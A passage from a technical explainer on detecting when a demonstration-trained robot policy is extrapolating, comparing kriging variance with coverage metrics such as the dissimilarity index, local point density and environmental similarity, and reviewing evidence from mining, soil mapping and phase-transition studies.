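For a mug at 0.5, halfway between the first two positions, k = (0.607, 0.607, 0.223). Solving Kλ = k gives the weights λ = (0.443, 0.443, 0). The reduction in variance is k′λ = 2 × 0.607 × 0.443 = 0.538, which leaves a kriging variance of 0.462.

For a mug at 2.5, just past the last position, k = (0.082, 0.223, 0.607) and the weights are (0, 0, 0.607). The reduction is 0.607² = 0.368, which leaves a variance of 0.632. Both mugs are five centimetres from the nearest demonstration, but the variance is more than a third higher for the mug outside the demonstrated range.

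The zero weights come from a peculiarity of the exponential kernel on a line. The correlation between 0 and 2.5 equals the correlation between 0 and 2 times the correlation between 2 and 2.5. So once the angle at 2 is known, the demonstrations on the far side of 2 add nothing to the prediction at 2.5.

The same calculation gives the values at positions farther out:

| Position of the mug | Distance to nearest example | Simple kriging variance | Weight of the mean | Ordinary kriging variance |
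|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.52 |

If wrist angles have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the expected error under simple kriging (the square root of the variance) is about 14 degrees at a distance of 0.5, 16 degrees at 2.5 and 20 degrees far away.

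The ordinary kriging variance approaches 1.52 far from the data, above the sill of 1. The prediction there is the estimated mean, so its error variance is the field's variance, 1, plus the variance of that estimate, 0.52. With three independent values, the estimate's variance would be 0.33. The three demonstrations are correlated, so they estimate the mean only about as precisely as 1.9 independent values would.

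Adding more demonstrations in the same stretch barely reduces the variance far away. Even if infinitely many noiseless demonstrations filled the line from 0 to 2, that variance would fall only from 1.52 to 1.50. Estimating the mean better requires demonstrations spread over several ranges, so that their values are nearly independent.

### What the other training points contribute

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, use a bound that separates the effect of distance from everything else. With a fixed covariance function, adding a training point can never raise the variance. A calculation that uses only the nearest point therefore gives an upper limit, and for a kernel that depends only on distance, this limit depends on nothing but the distance to that point and the noise:

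σ²(x₀) ≤ C(0) − C(h)² / (C(0) + τ²)

In the example, this limit is 0.63 at both 0.5 and 2.5. The actual variance at 0.5 is 0.17 lower because there is a second demonstration on the other side. At 2.5 the variance equals the limit, so kriging variance is just distance on a different scale.

How much the other points contribute depends heavily on the kernel. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1, the nearest point alone limits the variance to at most 0.22. The variance from all three points is 0.018 at 0.5 and 0.13 at 2.5, so the mug outside has about seven times the variance of the mug inside, compared with 1.4 times under the exponential kernel. The weights at 2.5 are 0.18, −0.48 and 1.15. A smooth field keeps its slope for some distance, and the negative weight on the middle demonstration continues that slope past the last one. An engineer who chooses a very smooth kernel therefore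 assumes that trends in the demonstrations hold a little way beyond them.

Kriging variance also depends on how the training points are clustered. *Kriging Interpolation*, a reference article from the geographic information science consortium UCGIS, lists clustering among the factors that determine how much influence each observation has. Suppose demonstrations have a noise variance of 0.5, and the mug is half a unit from the only demonstrated position. Under the exponential kernel, one demonstration there leaves a variance of 0.75. Ten at the same position leave 0.65, and an unlimited number would leave 0.63, because repetition averages out the noise but doesn't bring the demonstrations any closer to the mug. If there is instead one demonstration on each side of the mug, half a unit away, the variance is 0.61. These two demonstrations leave less variance than any number at the single position,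 although a simple count of nearby examples would rank them far lower.

This follows from the geometry of the variance. The field's value at each input can be pictured as an arrow whose length is its standard deviation, with a small angle between two arrows if their values are highly correlated. Weighted sums of the training arrows form a flat space, which duplicate arrows do not enlarge. Kriging finds the point in that space closest to the tip of the new input's arrow, and the variance is the square of the distance between them. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) proves the equivalent result for functions centred on the inputs, showing that posterior variance measures distance to the span of all the training functions rather than to any single one.

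Far from the data, the kriging variance barely changes with distance. The simple kriging variance is 0.998 at position 5 and differs from 1 only in the seventh decimal place at position 10, though the second mug is more than twice as far from the demonstrations. It would be practically the same at position 500. The ordinary kriging variance also levels off, but at a higher value.

These equal values do little harm to an alarm with a single threshold, since it should sound in all these places. They matter when an engineer wants to rank unfamiliar inputs, perhaps to decide which of two failed attempts was more unusual. The equal values are correct under the model, because kriging variance measures missing information about the action, and the demonstrations provide almost no information about positions beyond the range.

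In universal kriging, a third version of the method, the variance keeps growing away from the data instead of leveling off. This version replaces the constant mean with a trend of known shape and unknown coefficients, such as a straight line. With a straight-line trend and the exponential kernel, the three demonstrations give a variance of 0.47 at 0.5, 1.06 at 2.5, 2.2 at 3, 8.2 at 5 and 37 at 10. The variance grows because the slope of the line is uncertain, and an error in the slope matters more farther from the data. The variance can therefore rank distant points again, but the ranking depends on an assumption about how the right action changes where no data exist. A straight line cannot describe a wrist angle indefinitely, because the wrist has a limited range, and a curved trend would give different variances.

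### A score from 0 to 1

A variance in square degrees for the wrist and another in square centimetres for the hand are hard to compare. Dividing the simple kriging variance by the sill removes the units:

s(x₀) = σ²(x₀) / C(0) = 1 − k′K⁻¹k / C(0)

This extrapolation score is the share of the field's variance that the training data leave unexplained. It is 0 at a noiseless training input and approaches 1 where the data have no bearing on the action. If the nugget contains demonstration noise, the sill in the denominator should exclude that noise, because otherwise the score would level off below 1. If all components of an action have the same correlation function and noise-to-signal ratio, they have the same score, so it needs to be calculated only once for the whole action.

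In 1997, Krige proposed a similar measure called kriging efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the kriging variance to the variance of the true values. In mining, the true values are the average grades of whole blocks. Deutsch and colleagues explain that the efficiency is negative when the kriging variance exceeds the block variance. Krige called such cases anomalies because valuing the block at the mean would then be better, if the mean were known accurately. In the example, ordinary kriging gives a variance of 1.52 at the end of the line, which corresponds to an efficiency of −0.52. Simple kriging is therefore the better basis for a score that has to stay between 0 and 1, even if the engineer uses ordinary kriging for the prediction.

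*Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores* (2025) proposes a reversed version, the knowledge score, which measures how much the data have reduced the variance. It also stays between 0 and 1 for Gaussian models and does not change when the output is rescaled. If the score is below a threshold, the proposed detector reports that it cannot classify the input. Otherwise, it tests whether the observed output fits the prediction. A robot could likewise first check whether the demonstrations provide enough information about the input and, if they do, then check whether the policy's action is close to the one predicted from them.

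Neither score has a natural threshold. In the copper deposit that Deutsch and colleagues studied, with drill holes about 100 metres apart, average efficiency levelled off at around 0.3 as they used more samples, so the kriging variance was typically about 70% of the block variance at places surrounded by drill holes. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged much of a deposit that geologists would consider drilled. On a robot, a sensible threshold would depend on the scores at held-out demonstrations and, as with distance, on how much error the task allows.

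The weight of the mean, 1 − Σ λᵢ, is useful alongside the score. It is the weight that simple kriging gives to the prior mean rather than to any example. Deutsch and colleagues report that Rivoirard suggested it in 1987 as a check on the search for nearby samples, which should include more of them if the weight is large. If the weight is still large when the calculation includes all the data, the prediction depends largely on the assumed prior mean.

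Together, the variance and the weight of the mean can distinguish a gap inside the training data from the region beyond its edge. In the three-point example, the variance is 0.46 at both 0.5 and 2.31, but the mean has a weight of 0.11 at 0.5 and 0.27 at 2.31. Between two demonstrations, the data determine the general level of the wrist angle but not its exact value. Past the last demonstration, the general level also becomes uncertain.

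The mean's weight is harder to interpret with smooth kernels, because the weights on the examples can add up to more than one, which makes the mean's weight negative. Under the squared-exponential kernel, for example, it is −0.02 at 0.5. The weight also doesn't indicate whether the mean is a sensible action. If half the demonstrations pass a post on the left and half on the right, the mean action leads into the post.

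### The cost of using all the data

Kriging with all n training points means solving n equations in n unknowns. The time grows with n³ and the memory with n², as Mohammadi's account of fitting a Gaussian process notes. Fifty demonstrations of 200 images each give a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix, which takes about 800 megabytes at double precision and which a desktop computer can handle. With a hundred times as many images, the matrix would take 8 terabytes and the solution would take a million times as long.

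A robot can reuse part of the calculation for every camera image. Datamine's *Neighborhood Parameters Definition*, from a mining software manual, notes that K is the same for every target if the calculation uses all the data. The computer therefore inverts K once, and only k changes with each new image. Each new variance then takes about n² operations. That is 100 million for 10,000 training images, which is feasible several times a second, but a trillion for a million images, which is too slow for most robots.

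Consecutive images also cause a numerical problem because they are nearly identical. This gives K nearly identical rows, so small rounding errors can grow into large errors in the solution. Mohammadi describes the usual remedy of adding a small constant, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K. This makes the matrix more stable but treats the data as slightly noisy.

Geostatisticians often avoid the large matrix by using only the training points nearest the target. *Choosing an Adequate Number of Conditioning Data for Kriging* (Guo and Deutsch, 2008) recommends 30 points in one dimension, 40 in two and 60 in three. Solving the system for 60 points takes only about 200,000 operations, plus the search for neighbours, but each target needs a new system. The recommendations stop at three dimensions, so they don't cover embeddings with hundreds.

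Leaving out training points can only raise the simple kriging variance, so any error from this shortcut makes an alarm more likely. The error can be large if the neighbours are badly chosen. For example, the 60 images nearest to a new one may all come from a single demonstration and provide little more information than one image, while a second demonstration on the other side goes unused. Mining software has a similar problem with samples from the same drill hole. Deutsch and colleagues describe the standard solution, which is to cap the number of samples from each hole and from each direction around the target. A robot engineer could cap the number of images from each demonstration. Deutsch and colleagues also note that estimates can jump where the set of neighbours changes. On a moving robot, such a jump in the variance could set off a false alarm.

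Mohammadi names two families of sparse approximations, which keep some information from the whole dataset. Inducing-point methods summarise the data with a smaller set of m representative inputs, which typically reduces the time from n³ to nm². With 10,000 images and 500 representative inputs, this is a 400-fold reduction. Vecchia approximations put the data in order and let each value depend on only a few of the earlier ones, so most entries in the inverse matrix are zero.

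Some sparse approximations can fail to detect extrapolation. If a method represents the field as a sum of a few local bumps with random heights, the field has almost no variance where all the bumps are close to zero. The calculated variance then falls towards zero far from the training data, where the full calculation gives its highest value. Before using a sparse method to detect extrapolation, an engineer should check that its variance returns to the sill at inputs far outside the training data.

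## How do coverage metrics mark the limits of the training data?

Kriging needs a covariance function, which an engineer with fifty demonstrations may not be able to estimate reliably. Coverage metrics avoid this requirement by using distances, counts or ranges to measure how closely the training inputs surround a new input. Several come from environmental mapping, where researchers train flexible models on scattered field samples and then apply them to whole continents.

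### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, proposed a boundary around the training data called the area of applicability. To find it, the analyst first standardises each input variable by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, so that centimetres and degrees become comparable. The analyst then multiplies each standardised variable by its importance to the model, which Meyer and Pebesma measure by shuffling its values and recording how much the model's error grows.

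In this stretched space, the dissimilarity index of a new input x₀ is

DI(x₀) = minᵢ d(x₀, xᵢ) / d̄

where d is straight-line distance, the xᵢ are the training inputs, and d̄ is the average distance between all pairs of training inputs. An index of 0 means that the new input matches a training input on every variable with any weight. An index above 1 means that even the nearest training input is farther away than two training inputs are from each other on average.

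The threshold comes from cross-validation, which splits the training data into groups called folds. For each training input, the analyst calculates the index using only inputs from other folds. The threshold is the largest of these values, excluding any more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the 75th percentile. A new input is inside the area if its index does not exceed the threshold. Both the index and the threshold are divided by d̄, so d̄ does not affect this decision and only makes the index easier to compare between models.

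Inside the area, the model's average error should be about the same as its cross-validated error, even if that error is large. If a policy's wrist angles are off by an average of 15 degrees in cross-validation, they should be off by about 15 degrees on average inside its area. Any single prediction may be less accurate. Meyer and Pebesma describe the area as a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee, and note that an input far outside it may still get an accurate prediction.

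They used simulated maps of Europe, where they knew the true value everywhere, to test whether errors inside the area match the cross-validated error. They created 81 versions of an environmental variable from six climate variables. They sampled each version at 25, 50, 75 or 100 random locations, with three repeats, which gave 972 datasets. On each dataset they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, using the six relevant climate variables and 13 others. Errors inside the area matched the cross-validated error on average, and errors outside it were considerably larger. In one dataset with 50 locations and true values between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside.

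Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that these simulations suit the method well. The climate variables completely determine the simulated value, so most errors come from gaps in the training data. A policy can also make errors because its demonstrations are noisy or its cameras miss something relevant, and the index does not measure either problem.

The area also depends on how the analyst forms the folds. In another simulation, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 samples in tight clusters around 50 locations. When they assigned samples to folds at random, the cross-validated error was 0.019, and the true error inside the area was 0.022. When they held out whole clusters instead, the cross-validated error rose to 0.036, the area became much larger, and the true error inside it was 0.046. An analyst can therefore report a small area with a low error or a large area with a higher one, and either error estimate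 would be roughly right.

For a robot, the way images are assigned to folds could make the alarm useless. If an engineer assigns single camera images at random, almost every image has a near-copy from the same demonstration in another fold. The threshold is then so small that nearly every image from a new rollout falls outside the area. Keeping each demonstration within one fold gives a more realistic threshold and error estimate.

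Meyer and Pebesma also fit a curve that predicts error from the index, using several cross-validations with increasingly separated folds. An engineer could use such a curve to set the threshold at the largest index where the expected error is acceptable for the task. However, the curve's reliability is limited by the range of separations in the training data, and it cannot cover inputs more unusual than those the folds simulate.

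### What the nearest example leaves out

In the three-point example, a demonstrator grasped a mug at positions 0, 1 and 2. The distances between pairs are 1, 1 and 2, which average 4/3. Mugs at 0.5 and 2.5 are both half a unit from the nearest demonstration, so both have a dissimilarity index of 0.5 / (4/3) = 0.375. Standardising and weighting make no difference here, because with a single variable they multiply every distance by the same factor. But the kriging variance was 0.46 at 0.5 and 0.63 at 2.5, because only the mug at 0.5 has demonstrations on both sides.

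If each demonstration forms its own fold, the nearest demonstration in another fold is always one unit away. The threshold is then 0.75, and the area of applicability runs from −1 to 3. The demonstrations remove only 14% of the variance at position 3, but predicting each demonstration from the other two leaves a similar average variance of 0.83. The cross-validated error therefore still applies within the area, but it is almost as large as the error from guessing the mean, so the policy would be of little use.

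*Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that does not rely on a single neighbour. This measure, the local point density, is the number of training inputs whose distance from the new input is within the threshold for the area of applicability. It is zero outside the area and at least one inside. In the example, the threshold corresponds to a distance of one unit, so the density is 2 at position 0.5 and 1 at position 2.5.

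They compared the two measures on a simulated map of Europe, training one random forest on 100 randomly scattered locations and another on 100 locations in ten clusters. For each forest, they used cross-validation to fit one curve predicting error from the dissimilarity index and another predicting it from the density. They then checked both curves against the true errors inside the area.

| Training locations | Cross-validated error | True error inside the area | Variation in error explained by the index | Variation in error explained by the density |
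|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.054 | 0.044 | 57% | 74% |
| Clustered | 0.105 | 0.078 | 40% | 71% |

Density predicted error better in both cases, and its advantage was larger when the training data were clustered. The percentages refer to errors averaged over groups of places with similar scores, so the errors of single predictions would follow the curves less closely. For the clustered data, the density curve greatly overestimated the error in some parts of the map.

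As the table shows, average error inside the area of applicability was below the cross-validated error. But Schumacher and colleagues found that error varied a lot with the density of the training data, and exceeded the cross-validated error where few training points were similar to the input. A robot that spends most of its time in these thinly covered parts of the area will therefore have a higher average error than the engineer expects.

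Their example with real data, a map of plant species numbers in South America based on 703 sites, shows where this might matter. In the western Amazon, the index is low because at least one site has similar conditions, but the density is low because there are few such sites. The example can't show which measure is right, because nobody knows the true species numbers across the whole region.

Unlike kriging, counting gives every neighbour equal weight, even if it repeats another. Sixty nearly identical images from one demonstration give a density of 60. Counting demonstrations instead of images would remove most of this repetition, but the count would still ignore direction, so two demonstrations on the same side of a mug would score the same as one on each side.

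In comments published by the journal, a referee of the preprint *Estimation of local training data point densities* (2024) objected that Schumacher and colleagues had compared density only with the dissimilarity index and had not related it to traditional methods such as kriging. They replied that a comparison would not be particularly helpful because the methods make different assumptions, but agreed to discuss the differences. The final paper explains that density and kriging variance both show where data support a prediction, but only kriging variance requires a model of spatial correlation. It does not test the two against each other, so how much accuracy an engineer loses by omitting the covariance function remains an open question.

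### Checking one variable at a time

Ecologists who predict where a species could live have an older check, the multivariate environmental similarity surface, which Elith, Kearney and Phillips introduced in 2010. It scores each variable separately, using f, the percentage of training inputs with a smaller value than the new input. Within the training range, the score is 2f if f is at most 50 and 2(100 − f) if it is higher, so it is 100 at the median and falls towards 0 at the edges. Beyond the range, the score is negative, and its size is the distance past the nearest edge as a percentage of the range. The new input's overall score is its lowest score on any variable.

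One of the three demonstrations lies below position 0.5, so f is 33 and the score is 67. Position 2.5 lies beyond the range of 0 to 2 by a quarter of the range's width, so its score is −25. The sign alone distinguishes the mug inside the demonstrated range from the one outside it, which the dissimilarity index does not do.

| Position of the mug | Dissimilarity index | Inside the area of applicability? | Local point density | Environmental similarity |
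|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | Yes | 2 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 0.375 | Yes | 1 | −25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Yes, on the boundary | 1 | −50 |
| 5 | 2.25 | No | 0 | −150 |

The environmental similarity score is also easy to explain to an operator, because it identifies the variable responsible. If table height causes a negative score, the engineer can see what to demonstrate next. But Meyer and Pebesma object that methods based on the minimum and maximum of each variable miss gaps in the data and new combinations of familiar values. The convex hull test also fails when the training mugs are evenly spaced around the rim of a square box. A mug in the exact middle would have the median value on both coordinates and score 100, the highest possible, although its dissimilarity index would be high.

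Simple kriging variance levels off far from the data, but the index and the similarity score keep changing, so they can still rank two remote inputs by distance.

### Scoring a whole deployment

An alarm has to score one input at a time, and the dissimilarity index, the local point density and the environmental similarity surface all do this. Before a robot starts work at a new table, an engineer may instead want to know whether the demonstrations cover the whole job. Fill distance and comparisons of nearest-neighbour distances measure this coverage, and both require a sample of the inputs that the robot is likely to encounter.

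Fill distance is the largest gap in the training set. Climaco and Garcke (2023), in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression*, define it for a pool of inputs D as

h = maxₓ minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

where x runs over the pool and the xᵢ are the training inputs. Suppose the pool is every position in a 30-centimetre square box. With demonstrations on a grid with 10-centimetre spacing, the fill distance is 7.1 centimetres, the distance from the centre of a grid cell to its corners. With demonstrations only along the rim, it is at least 15 centimetres, because the middle is empty. If the pool also includes a mug ten centimetres outside the box, the fill distance is at least ten centimetres for either layout.

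Climaco and Garcke prove an upper bound on the largest expected error in the pool that grows linearly with the fill distance. The bound assumes a limit on how fast the correct answer and the model's error change with the input. For example, suppose the correct wrist angle and the policy's angle each change by at most 2 degrees per centimetre, and the policy is within 3 degrees of the demonstrator at every training position. Seven centimetres from the nearest demonstration, the correct angle can have moved up to 14 degrees one way and the policy's angle up to 14 degrees the other way, so the error is at most 3 + 14 + 14 = 31 degrees.

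The limit on the rate of change plays much the same role as the covariance function in kriging. The error bound based on this limit, like kriging's, fails where the right action changes abruptly.

A single remote input can set the fill distance for the whole pool, so it is a poor guide to typical performance. Climaco and Garcke studied farthest point sampling, which builds a training set by repeatedly adding the input farthest from those already chosen. In tests with two regression models on three datasets, the method greatly reduced the largest error compared with other selection methods. They also give examples where reducing the fill distance did not lower the average error much compared with random selection. Farthest point sampling might therefore suit a robot engineer if one bad grasp could break something, but probably not if the aim is a higher overall success rate.

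Comparing distributions of nearest-neighbour distances takes into account every deployment input, not just the one farthest from the training data. The engineer measures the distance from each deployment input to its nearest training input, and from each held-out input in cross-validation to the nearest input in the other folds. If the deployment distances are mostly longer, cross-validation has tested the policy on easier inputs than it will receive in deployment, so the cross-validation error estimate is too low.

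In 2022, Milà and colleagues turned this comparison into a procedure called nearest neighbour distance matching. It selects the data to leave out so that the distances in cross-validation approximately match those in deployment. Schumacher and colleagues used a later version with ten folds to set their thresholds. The threshold was higher for the clustered locations (0.77) than for the scattered ones (0.41) because predicting the rest of Europe from ten clusters involves longer distances.

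Matching also addresses a weakness of the area of applicability, whose threshold limits only how far an input may be from the training data. If every input in a deployment lay just inside the boundary, the average error would probably exceed the cross-validated error. A policy's mistakes affect its later inputs, so images from rollouts would be a more realistic sample of a robot's deployment than images from additional demonstrations.

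### Weights from the model under test

The importance weights make the area of applicability specific to one model. In the simulation with 50 locations, Meyer and Pebesma found that the index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error when weighted and 0.62 when unweighted. But the weights come from the model being assessed, so any variable that the model wrongly leaves out is also missing from the index.

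Suppose a policy receives a mug's position along a line and the angle of its handle. The demonstrations cover many positions, but the handle angle varies little, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The policy learns to use only the position, so the handle angle has an importance of zero. A new mug is then at a demonstrated position, but its handle is 90 degrees, or 18 standard deviations, from any demonstrated angle. If both variables are roughly normal and unrelated, the dissimilarity index is about 10 without importance weights, but with them it is 0, the same as for an exact copy of a demonstration.

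If the handle doesn't affect the right grasp, the weighted index is correct and the unweighted one would cause a false alarm. But the weighted index misses an obvious failure if the robot has to grasp the handle. The demonstrations aren't enough to tell which is true, just as demonstrations at a single table height aren't enough to tell how far they apply to other heights. Kriging has the same problem, but an engineer can at least see the length scale for handle angle and shorten it as a precaution.

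Another referee of the preprint raised a related concern, that environmental data can contain spurious correlations. Schumacher and colleagues replied that the model does not distinguish causal variables from others, so their density measure doesn't either. They argued that if a model relies on a spurious variable, staying close to the training data matters even more, and testing the model on separate regions should usually expose the problem. This is a reasonable answer for a variable the model wrongly uses, because that variable has a high weight and any change in it counts as novel, but it doesn't help with a variable the model wrongly ignores. Cross-validation would not reveal the handle problem either, since the handle points the same way in every fold.

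Meyer and Pebesma recognise part of this weakness. They note that the area of applicability leaves out any influence that the model leaves out, and they suggest that experts could set the weights before modelling. Their software, documented in *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026), lets users supply their own weights or switch them off. A robot engineer could calculate the index both with and without weights. If an input looks familiar only with weights, something the policy ignores has changed, and a person could check whether it matters.

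Meyer and Pebesma also concede that weighting has no formal statistical justification, although it makes distances in many dimensions easier to compare. The scale of each variable is also an open choice. Replacing a variable with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can change the area considerably.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested a version of the method on embeddings, so their results are more relevant to a camera-based policy. They trained a linear model to predict tree height from satellite embeddings, then measured the average distance from each test pixel to the five nearest training pixels, weighting each dimension by its coefficient in the model. When they trained the model only on Europe and tested it elsewhere, the rank correlation between distance and error was 0.44. When they trained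 it on the other continents and tested it on Europe, the correlation was −0.04, so distance did not predict error.

One possible reason is that 92.5% of the European pixels lay inside the area of applicability, so few were novel enough for distance to matter. This explanation fits Meyer and Pebesma's simulations, in which error estimates based on the index accounted for only 21% of the variation in true error inside the area, on average. The index may be better at separating familiar inputs from very unfamiliar ones than at ranking inputs that are all fairly familiar.

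The source of the weights also affected how well distances ranked errors. Benson and colleagues recalculated the distances in a sparse code, which describes each pixel with a few active features out of about a thousand. With weights from the linear model, the new distances ranked errors better than the original ones in 165 of 208 tests, compared with 129 using importance weights from a random forest.

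Measuring distance between a policy's own embeddings would avoid separate weights, but training also shapes the embeddings, so they may not retain the handle angle. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) used simulated and measured radar images to compare novelty in a network's internal space with the network's accuracy. They concluded that detecting novel inputs this way cannot replace measuring performance.

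Even with perfect weights, a coverage metric would not detect concept shift, Benson and colleagues' term for a change in which action is right. If a robot's new owner wants mugs lifted by the rim instead of the handle, the camera images stay the same, so every coverage metric gives the same score. Only new demonstrations or corrections from the owner would reveal the change.

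## Does kriging variance rise where predictions fail?

Unlike a dissimilarity index, which is only a distance, kriging variance is an expected squared error, so experiments can check it against actual errors. They need to test two claims separately. The ranking claim is that inputs with higher variance have larger errors on average. The size claim is that the variance matches the average squared error, so where the variance is 100 square degrees, squared errors should average about 100 square degrees.

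An alarm can work if kriging variance only ranks inputs correctly by expected error. If every variance were a tenth of what it should be, an engineer could still set a threshold from held-out demonstrations, and the same inputs would exceed it. A rule such as "stop if the expected wrist error is more than 9 degrees" also needs the variance to be the right size. Problems with two or three inputs are the fairest test of both ranking and size, because they leave out the separate difficulties of high dimension.

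### Across a phase transition

A phase transition is a change in a system's behaviour at a critical value of temperature or some other control, as when a heated magnet loses its magnetism. In *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026) trained models on one side of such transitions and tested them on the other.

The test of a Gaussian process's variance used two datasets, each with two inputs. One came from a formula for the free energy of a ferromagnet, with temperature and magnetization as inputs. The ferromagnet's transition is at a temperature of 1.5 in the formula's units. The training points had temperatures between 2 and 3, and the test points between 1 and 2. The other dataset contained measurements of electrons emitted by a superconductor, with temperature and electron energy as inputs. The superconductor's transition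 is at about 90 kelvin. The training points were between 95 and 150 kelvin, and the test points between 65 and 95. Each run drew 2,000 points from the training region and held out a fifth of them, and the results are averages over five runs.

Wei and colleagues chose their covariance function with a search procedure instead of fitting a variogram. The procedure added and multiplied standard kernels, fitted each combination by maximum likelihood, and kept the one with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Once the covariance function is fixed, the variance has the same formula as kriging variance.

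Inside the training region, the variance matched the squared error well, and almost every point lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. Below the transition, the variance was too small by a factor of about ten for the ferromagnet and five for the superconductor. If the errors were normally distributed around zero, 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 46% of the time for the ferromagnet and 62% for the superconductor. But the variance still followed the shape of the error, and Wei and colleagues conclude that it shows where predictions fail, though not by how much.

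The support for the ranking claim is weaker than it looks because they averaged both the error and the variance over the second input before comparing them. The match therefore shows that both grow as the temperature moves away from the training region, but plain distance in temperature would have grown too. They also report that the variance increasingly underestimates the error further from the training region, so no single correction factor would fix it.

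The Gaussian process itself predicted well beyond the training region, with an average error of about 5.5% of the standard deviation of the true values on both datasets. A neural network trained on the same regions had average errors of 29% and 23%, and its mean squared error was about 6 times the Gaussian process's on the ferromagnet and 13 times on the superconductor. An engineer who used the variance to monitor the network would therefore have underestimated its errors by much more than a factor of ten or five. Most robot policies are neural networks, so the network's errors are the relevant ones for judging the variance as an alarm.

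### An upper limit on the error

As an alternative, Wei and colleagues propose an upper limit on the error that requires no correct answers from the new region. It assumes that the model's error is a weighted sum of known features, such as a constant, the position and the position squared. For a column of weights w, the mean squared error is w′Bw in the training region and w′Aw in the new one, where B and A hold the average products of the features in each region. The largest possible ratio between the two errors is the largest λ for which

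Av = λBv

has a non-zero solution v. Multiplying the mean squared error on held-out training data by λ gives the limit.

The limit depends heavily on which shapes of error the engineer allows. Suppose demonstrations evenly cover a strip 20 centimetres long, where a policy's typical wrist error is 3 degrees. The robot then works on the next 20 centimetres. If the error is the same everywhere, λ is 1 and the limit is 3 degrees. If the error can vary linearly with position, λ is 13.9 and the limit is 11 degrees. If it can vary quadratically, λ is 254 and the limit is 48 degrees.

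The guarantee holds only if the true error has one of the allowed shapes. Wei and colleagues say this condition holds exactly only for the ferromagnet. Even there it seems to hold only approximately, because their free-energy formula contains inverse powers of temperature, which a polynomial in temperature cannot match exactly. Still, the limit stayed above the measured error on all five of their datasets, at every training size they tried.

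For a Gaussian process with a flexible kernel, the limit is infinite, because the kernel allows functions that are almost zero throughout the training region and huge outside it. Wei and colleagues instead use a model built from a finite number of random waves. Its errors resembled those of the Gaussian process, but the guarantee for the random-wave model does not apply to the Gaussian process.

The limit also covers the average over a region, but an alarm has to work on one input at a time. If the new region shrinks to a single input x₀ with features φ(x₀), λ becomes φ(x₀)′B⁻¹φ(x₀), which is proportional to the variance of a prediction from ordinary linear regression on the same features. For a single input, the method therefore gives a quantity closely related to kriging variance.

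A few test runs in the new region do not reliably measure the error there. On the ferromagnet, the mean squared error at 20 random test points was less than half the true value more often than not, presumably because a few places with large errors account for most of the average. This tendency to underestimate the error disappeared only with several hundred points.

### Errors in mines and fields

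Mines supply far more test data, though usually from inside the sampled area. *Comparison Between Kriging Variance and Interpolation Variance as Uncertainty Measurements* (da Rocha and Yamamoto, 2000) used assays from nearly 7,000 drill holes at the Capanema iron mine in Brazil, most of them on a grid with 28.8-metre spacing. The study used ordinary kriging to predict the values at each hole from its neighbours. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the true values for iron and 0.80 for silica, but the width of the intervals calculated from the kriging variance showed no correlation with the size of the errors.

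The grid makes it almost impossible for the kriging standard deviation to pass this test of ranking errors. Most holes have the same arrangement of neighbours, and the standard deviations fell into only three to five groups. If errors are normal and the standard deviation varies by 10% around its average, even a perfectly correct standard deviation has a correlation of only 0.13 with the absolute error. With 50% variation, the correlation is 0.51. The apparent failure at the mine is therefore weak evidence about inputs outside the training data, where the variance changes most.

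The intervals meant to contain 95% of the true grades contained 82%, for both iron and silica, but this doesn't settle the claim about size either. Da Rocha and Yamamoto divided the standard deviation by the square root of the number of samples, which is correct for the uncertainty of an average but makes intervals for single predictions too narrow.

Soil maps give a better test of whether kriging variance is the right size. In *Kriging prior Regression*, Schmidinger, Barkov and colleagues (2025) predicted organic carbon, clay content and acidity in six fields in Germany and Brazil, each with 62 to 250 samples. Ordinary kriging gave decent uncertainty estimates for most of the 18 tasks. Regression kriging, which trains a machine-learning model and then applies kriging to its remaining errors, consistently gave intervals that were too narrow.

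The cause was the kind of overfitting that Roberts and colleagues warn about. The variance was too small because it was calculated from the model's residuals on its own training data. Using errors on held-out samples instead solved the problem.

Some evidence also supports the ranking claim for places between samples. Lou, Luo and Meng (2024), in *GeoConformal Prediction*, estimated uncertainty from errors on held-out data, weighting nearby points more heavily, and found that their estimates aligned closely with kriging variance. Like the soil study, theirs did not test places beyond the samples.

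### The same variance for smooth and erratic neighbourhoods

Critics of kriging variance have long objected that its formula contains no observed values once the covariance function is fixed. Suppose the three demonstrations at positions 0, 1 and 2 have wrist angles of 10, 12 and 14 degrees. If the middle angle were 50 degrees instead, the kriging variance at position 0.5 would be the same, although most people would trust a prediction there much less. Da Rocha and Yamamoto cite a 1989 paper by Journel and Rossi, who argued that the variance measures only the layout of the samples, not uncertainty.

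The objection fails if the field is Gaussian and the covariance function is correct everywhere, because erratic angles then occur by chance and contain no information about the size of the error at 0.5. In practice, erratic angles suggest that the field varies more here than elsewhere, so the real weakness is the assumption that one covariance function fits the whole area. A measure of data layout is also much of what an engineer wants from an extrapolation alarm, which is meant to show whether there are informative demonstrations near the input.

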